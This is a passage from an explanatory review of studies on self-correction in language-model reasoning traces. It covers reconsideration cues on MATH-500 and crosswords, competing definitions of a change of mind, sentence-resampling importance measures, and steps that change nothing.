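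Training didn't make the shifts more helpful. At a temperature of 0.7, traces with a shift weren't consistently more accurate than traces without one at any stage of training. However, 950 steps of RL raised the 1.5B model's score on MATH-500 only from 31% to 35%, so we can't conclude much from these runs about longer or more successful training.

On MATH-500, shifts were associated with lower accuracy at all four temperatures, though the gap narrowed as the temperature rose. On crosswords, they were associated with higher accuracy at low temperatures, but this advantage weakened and may have reversed at 0.7. The advantage was 3.3 points when traces were compared on the same clue and averaged over temperatures, which could be due to chance. Crosswords may suit reconsidering because a model can reject an answer that has the wrong number of letters. The prompt also told the model to reject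 such answers and to begin the new attempt with "Wait, we need to reconsider."

The researchers also defined a stricter "aha" event. The model must have failed a problem and shown few shifts at every earlier checkpoint, and its responses with a shift must then do better than its responses overall. In the MATH-500 runs, at most 0.6% of problem-checkpoint combinations qualified under the thresholds they selected. Such events were bound to be rare, because each combination had only eight responses. At a shift rate of 2.6%, no more than about a fifth of the combinations would be expected to contain any shift.

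Another limitation is that the mathematics prompt imposed a cap of 750 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 took 2,241 tokens on average to reach its first answer on MATH-500 in the study by Kang and colleagues. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested the original DeepSeek-R1 with the same kind of prompt, it solved only about half of the problems, so it was probably not reasoning as it normally does. They also report two shift rates for it on MATH-500, at most 0.25% in the main text and about 5% in an appendix.

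### Telling a model to reconsider

In another experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro queried the models again after each response with "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The model gained 0.45 points on crosswords and almost nothing on Rush Hour.

The published counts for MATH-500 show how often each model fixed a wrong answer and how often it spoiled a right one:

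| Model | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 23% | 23% | +8.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 17% | +6.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 37% | −4.2 points |

The 1.5B model was as likely to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one. It still ended with more right answers because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Only the 7B model was clearly more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one.

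The cue worked best when the model had been uncertain. In a follow-up with the 1.5B model and three other wordings of the cue, each one-standard-deviation increase in the entropy of the first response multiplied the odds of a correct second answer by 2.2 to 2.5. This held after adjusting for the problem and for whether the first answer was correct. Shifts that the model made on its own showed no such benefit, even among the fifth of responses with the highest entropy.

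According to the paper's abstract, triggered shifts "reliably" improve accuracy under high entropy, which is hard to reconcile with the overall loss of accuracy in the Llama model. The experiment also didn't include a second query with a neutral prompt, so some of the gain may come from another 750 tokens of reasoning rather than from the instruction to reconsider.

### One trace, several labels

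These results depend on what researchers count as a change of mind. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) uses yet another rule. *The First Impression Problem* splits a trace at "Wait", "But" or blank lines, and takes the earliest piece that contains the final answer as the point where the model first reached it. Here is how the two "Waits" in the pencil trace would probably fare:

| Rule | "Wait, 3 × 24 is 72, not 62." | "Wait, let me check that." |
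|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Correction | Confirmation |
| d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, GPT-4o's instructions | Shift | No shift |
| d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, human annotators' instructions | No shift | No shift |
| *The First Impression Problem* | Before the first answer | After the first answer |

The human annotators had to ignore minor arithmetic fixes and look for a change of method, so they would reject the one genuine correction in the trace. In *The First Impression Problem*, the "first answer" is by definition the same as the final answer, so the text after it can never contain a correction to the final answer.

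Human annotators disagree even when they follow the same instructions, with an average pairwise kappa of only 0.42 on 20 traces. GPT-4o agreed better with the majority vote (0.79), but 20 traces are too few to show whether it is reliable. Kou and colleagues also found that a language model can badly misjudge how common revisions are.

### Resampling from a single sentence

Researchers can test whether a sentence matters by having the model continue from that point many times, with and without the sentence. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors* with the distilled Qwen-14B model. They used one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

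For every sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote something else at that point. They dropped alternatives that meant much the same as the original. They then compared the distributions of final answers using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$\text{importance} = \sum_a p_{\text{without}}(a)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{without}}(a)}{p_{\text{with}}(a)}$$

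Suppose the correct answer is 55, and without a given sentence the model reaches it in 40% of continuations and answers 45 in the rest. The sentence's importance is 0.55 bits if keeping it raises the share of correct answers to 80%, and 0.45 bits if keeping it lowers the share to 10%. An important sentence can therefore make the correct answer less likely.

Sentences that express doubt, backtrack or set out a plan had high importance. Those that calculate, recall facts or check earlier work had low importance. The results for backtracking and planning were similar in the distilled Llama-8B model.

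In one trace, the model clearly corrects a real mistake. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. In sentence 12 it decides to re-check this, and in sentence 13 it starts converting the number to decimal instead. It gets 419,430, which has 19 binary digits, notices the conflict, checks its arithmetic and realises that it had counted a leading zero. The success rate of the continuations fell steadily up to sentence 12 and jumped at sentence 13.

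Asking the model for an immediate answer at sentence 13 doesn't reveal this turning point, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet. Hwang and colleagues found their jumps in answer probability using immediate answers of this kind, so a jump may appear at a calculation even though an earlier decision had made that progress likely.

Backtracking can strongly affect what a model writes next without leading to a correction. In another trace, the model must count how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It counts 48 fours in the units place instead of 49 and gets a difference of 89. It then writes "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." That sentence made a full re-check 32 percentage points more likely, but the trace still ended with a wrong answer.

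These findings are compatible with those of Kang and colleagues. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model could get right or wrong, and they excluded the part of each trace after the answer had settled, where most confirmations occur. They also acknowledge that they didn't formally examine error correction. Ten problems are enough to show that some changes of mind matter, but not how often they do.

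### Checks that change nothing

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) measures how much each step in a trace causally contributes to the model's final prediction. It calls steps with almost no effect "decorative". In Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6, more than 30% of the steps on MATH problems scored 0.005 or less on this measure. Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps largely preserved performance.

These figures cover steps of every kind, so they don't measure the share of self-checks that is decorative. A step with a low score may also have been useful. If a model works out 3 × 24 = 72 twice, removing one calculation may not change the answer, but removing both could make it wrong. The result for removing half the steps is stronger evidence of waste because many steps were removed together, though the remaining half could still include one copy of every necessary calculation.

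A check that finds no error may also have been worth making, because the model can't identify the wrong answers beforehand. In the invented table at the start of this section, at least 700 of the 1,000 re-checks change nothing, and accuracy still rises by 2.5 points. Whether that justifies the extra tokens depends on how much a wrong answer matters and on what else the tokens could be used for, such as a second independent attempt.

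Confirming an answer adds little certainty if the check is weak. If all 245 traces that stay wrong in that table keep the same wrong answer, an answer that survives the re-check is right 74% of the time (700 of 945), compared with 71.5% before the re-check. If the model caught 80% of its errors instead of 14%, with everything else the same, a surviving answer would be right 92% of the time.
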